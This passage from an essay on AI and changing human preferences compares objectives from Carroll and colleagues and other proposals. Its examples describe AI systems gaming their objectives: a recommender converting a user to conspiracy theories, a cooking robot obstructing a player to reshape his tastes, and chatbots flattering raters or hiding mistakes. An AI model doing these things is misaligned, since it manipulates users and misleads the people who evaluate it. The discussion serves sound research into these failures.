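She should play games according to her initial values, but the piano according to her current or final values. The machine already has complete information about how she would change, so more data would not settle which values it should use.

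Even the verdicts for the piano depend on the scale we use for the child's values, which her choices can't determine. Suppose we double the numbers for the child who has had a year of games, so that she values piano at 2 and games at 12. If we also halve her β, the formula predicts the same choices as before. But two years of games now score 5 + 12 = 17 by current values and 12 + 12 = 24 by final values, which beats the piano's 12 and 20, so the recommendation changes to games.

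Adding up current or final values therefore requires a common scale for the enthusiasm of two possible versions of the child, only one of whom will exist. Carroll and colleagues note that such comparisons are contested and try not to take sides. Asking the child for ratings would not help much. If she knew how the machine would use them, she could rate the piano at −100 today to protect her games, and as a future pianist she could exaggerate just as much in the piano's favor.

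### Five more objectives, and what goes wrong

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Suppose that the child would play games if the machine did nothing. The remaining five objectives would then give these results:

| Objective | How it scores a plan | Choice for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the values she would have had each year if left alone | Games, by 11 to 3 |
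| Constrained | By current values, allowing only plans that leave her values as they would otherwise have been | Games, the only plan allowed |
| Myopic | By current values, looking one year ahead | Games, by 5 to 2 and then 6 to 1 |
| Privileged | By one set of values that the designers select | Piano if they select the pianist's values, otherwise games |
| Unanimous | A plan must do at least as well as inaction by every set of values she might have | Games, because her initial values count against the piano |

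All eight objectives have serious faults. Scoring each action by a person's values at the time rewards a machine for making people easier to please. In one of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one a system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. Over three rounds, the system scores 100 if it converts him and 30 if it leaves him alone. Systems that learn from clicks which videos or posts to recommend have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

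Another example uses a cooking game in which doing a task makes the player enjoy it more, much as Aristotle thought people learn to enjoy an activity by practising it. At first, the player likes only delivering soups. Each soup requires three onions, so a player who loved handling onions would have more to enjoy. A robot scored by the player's current values can therefore raise its score by blocking the plates until the player gives up and starts handling onions.

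A machine built to satisfy a person's final values has even more freedom, because her earlier objections don't count if she ends up content. This objective is open to the same criticism as retrospective endorsement. Training on human ratings comes close to it when raters judge an answer after reading it, because a chatbot can then score well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

Using people's initial values can lock them into those values or make them miserable, even though it seems safer. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, it would work to keep him one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

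The natural-shifts objective would let Bob change his mind in the ordinary way. But it would not help anyone develop further than they would have on their own, and it would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. The constrained objective rules out that kind of influence, but it also rules out most good teaching.

A myopic system cannot plan a long campaign to change someone, but some kinds of influence bring immediate rewards. A system rewarded only for immediate clicks will keep writing misleading headlines, even though they later lose readers' trust. Privileged values work well if the designers select the right ones, which was the original problem. The unanimous rule, which Carroll and colleagues themselves propose, often leaves doing nothing as the only permitted option. It lets the seven-year-old veto any lessons she would not have chosen,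 even if the pianist she might become would have valued them greatly.

They add a case that makes a general solution look unlikely. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more, even for times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Most people would still feel better about nudging Diana than about converting Bob, but no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

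The missing facts are the kind that distinguished the pianist from Pollak's smoker, such as whether the change rested on false beliefs and whether the new activity is worth wanting. A fuller model could include some of them, but somebody would have to decide which ones and how much they count, and people disagree about both.

### How much assistants change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much real systems can influence people's political views, in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers used 19 language models to try to change participants' views on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive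 also tended to make their claims less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

By Bowles's test, that part of the change was more than a reaction to the conversation. But people's views of a policy depend heavily on what they believe it would do, so the experiments do not show that the models changed what anyone ultimately wanted. The models were also being used to persuade people, unlike an assistant helping with a recipe.

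Evidence about ordinary use comes mostly from older systems. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They also followed the news less, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the way Facebook selects posts.

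It would be rash to conclude that a company can use an assistant to give people whatever wants it chooses, or that a school can. The figures on training matter more for design, because how far a model shifts people's attitudes depends a good deal on what its makers reward, so they can partly control it.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI designers stop treating people's preferences as the target. They accept that a machine can safely learn a reward function for a narrow job such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how much they would pay for better quality. But they would design an assistant that stays with someone for years to follow the standards of its social role.

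People judge a babysitter, a news service and a personal trainer by different standards, and only some of these roles include changing what a person feels like doing. Someone who hires a trainer can expect nudges when she is tired, but a news service should not turn its readers into conspiracy theorists. A piano teacher may try to make a child love music, while a babysitter who did so all evening against the child's wishes would be overstepping.

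A general-purpose assistant has no such familiar role, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal assistant. It does not assume that it knows what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It may refuse to help her harm others. It lets her values grow in "normatively acceptable" ways, without manipulating or restricting them.

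That last phrase is the hardest part to apply, because an engineer has to know which ways of changing someone's values are acceptable. The paper leaves this for society to decide, and societies have sometimes decided badly. Ruth's village had clear standards for how an aunt should treat a niece, and her aunts were probably meeting them when they laughed at the cousin who wanted to repair tractors.

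### Recording the reasons behind a want

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning institutions as well as machines with what people value. In their example, a person wants real connection, which a platform measures as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue. They argue that the problem lies partly in how engineers and economists represent values. A preference ranking records that someone prefers A to B but not why, so it doesn't distinguish an addiction from a commitment. Written principles such as "be helpful" are no better, because they don't specify what counts as help when a student asks for the answers to an exam.

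One proposal is to build *thick models of value*, which would record how a person's values fit together and what justifies them. Such a model could separate what the person cares about for its own sake from what they want only as a means. It could also treat some changes as improvements, for example when a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one. A ranking of preferences cannot do this. If a society comes to reject slavery, rankings from before and after would show only that people's preferences changed.

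One method already exists on a small scale. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in deciding. Some first said that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they spoke of giving her opportunities to consult trusted mentors or to connect the choice with her own faith. Participants also judged which values would make someone wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair.

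The interview may have uncovered what these people already cared about, or it may have moved them towards an answer that is easier for a chatbot to record. We can't tell which from their agreement afterwards, because people who have been gently persuaded by an interviewer will also think the conversation was fair. A believer could add that obeying scripture is itself part of living well for her, and that a method that filters it out as a slogan is not neutral.

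The paper's open questions include how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation, and it describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Even a complete model would record reasons that people had learned from others. Ruth's relatives taught her to want a life at home and taught her what to say in its favour.

### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran take it for granted that AI systems will shape people's wants and ask which changes to permit. They cite Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habituation as an example of deliberate shaping that people accept. A system, in their proposal, should try to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five conditions:

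- *Inner coherence*: it should not set her momentary wants, goals, commitments and values against one another beyond some limit.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she should not look back on what happened with more than a set amount of regret.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some comparison.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what she wants.
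- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Ruth's case shows that some of these conditions are easy to meet. Her wants fit together well and she endorses her upbringing, so an assistant that had raised her as her village did could satisfy inner coherence and reflective endorsement. It would fail epistemic integrity only if it had told her something false, such as that women cannot learn bookkeeping. A child who slowly becomes a contented snob might also pass. Aristotle would have objected, but none of these conditions requires the new wants to be good.

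What bounded influence permits depends almost entirely on the alternative with which the machine's effect is compared. After a year of piano the child in the example has values of 10 and 3, and after a year of games 1 and 6. Plotted as points on a graph, these pairs are about 9.5 apart, so a limit of 5 would forbid the lessons if the alternative were leaving her to her games. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. If a tutor would have changed her in the same way, the distance is zero and the limit allows the lessons.

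They call the conditions normative choices, say that others could be reasonable, and leave the limits, the comparison and the measures of distance for later work. They also accept that comparison with no intervention is a poor standard for someone whose wants are already moving towards addiction or violence. The framework is useful because it makes designers' assumptions easier to see, but it gives no independent reason to accept them.

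### Socialising the machine

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) asks how people might bring up a machine. In its mathematical model, copies of an AI agent repeatedly choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only those that take the rewarded action leave new copies. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the rest. Agents that always finish the task die out the first time the rule is rewarded, because every copy makes the same mistake at once. The population grows fastest if 80 per cent of copies finish the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. An agent that keeps track of past rewards gradually learns this mixture, and the paper calls the process socialisation when people supply the rewards. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo it, though this takes longer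 if the agent has more experience and remembers it. The paper also reports experiments with small neural networks, but does not claim that deployed language models work the same way. It acknowledges that a bad environment can socialise an agent as effectively as a good one, so whoever supplies the rewards faces the same questions as a parent. If the agent's behaviour changes what those people reward, it will be learning from a standard that it has helped to change.

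### Taking people at their word

The proposals to replace or restrict preferences all give designers some say over what people should come to want. Someone has to write the standards for the role, decide which statements express values and which are only slogans, or set the limit on influence. This is the best argument for having machines keep to people's stated preferences. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people has a reach more like a ministry of education's than a parent's. It also has its own interests, and if it may overrule a customer whose wants are incoherent or badly formed, it will be tempted to find fault with the wants that cost it money.

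Stated preferences also leave more room for change than the example of the child suggests. Someone like Callard's Bill, who wants to learn to appreciate classical music, could ask an assistant for help, and the assistant would follow his stated preference by trying to change his tastes. Diana could ask on a good day for nudges on bad ones, whereas Bob would never have asked to be turned into a conspiracy theorist. Advance requests therefore let us distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which we could not do from the numbers.

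People sometimes give contradictory instructions. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, she has no way to bind herself, but if it always follows her first, she can never change her mind. She could avoid much of this problem by saying at the start how long the restriction should last and how she can cancel it.

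The more serious difficulty is that what people say they want depends partly on the assistant. If a company trains it to maximise Alice's satisfaction, the assistant may score better by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her of them. She will then sincerely say that she is happy with burgers. Taking people at their word therefore protects them only if the company does not reward the assistant for changing what they say. Designers have to set this limit on influence. They cannot stay neutral by doing nothing, because even the order in which an assistant lists options can affect what people choose, as the ticked boxes did for Halpern's patients.

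A rule against deceiving users, or against training a model to be persuasive without their agreement, is easier to defend, however, than one that favours coherent lives or values that a chatbot rates as wiser, because it assumes much less about what makes a life good. For adults, it seems best to start from what they say they want and add restrictions that assume little about the good life, even though this will leave some people with wants that a wise friend would have questioned.

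This leaves open what a machine should do when a seven-year-old says she would rather play games than practise the piano. If it obeys her, she will probably never find out what the piano could have meant to her. If it teaches her anyway, it is doing what the pianist's parents did, and it needs her parents' permission and a justification for the lessons that she could later examine for herself.
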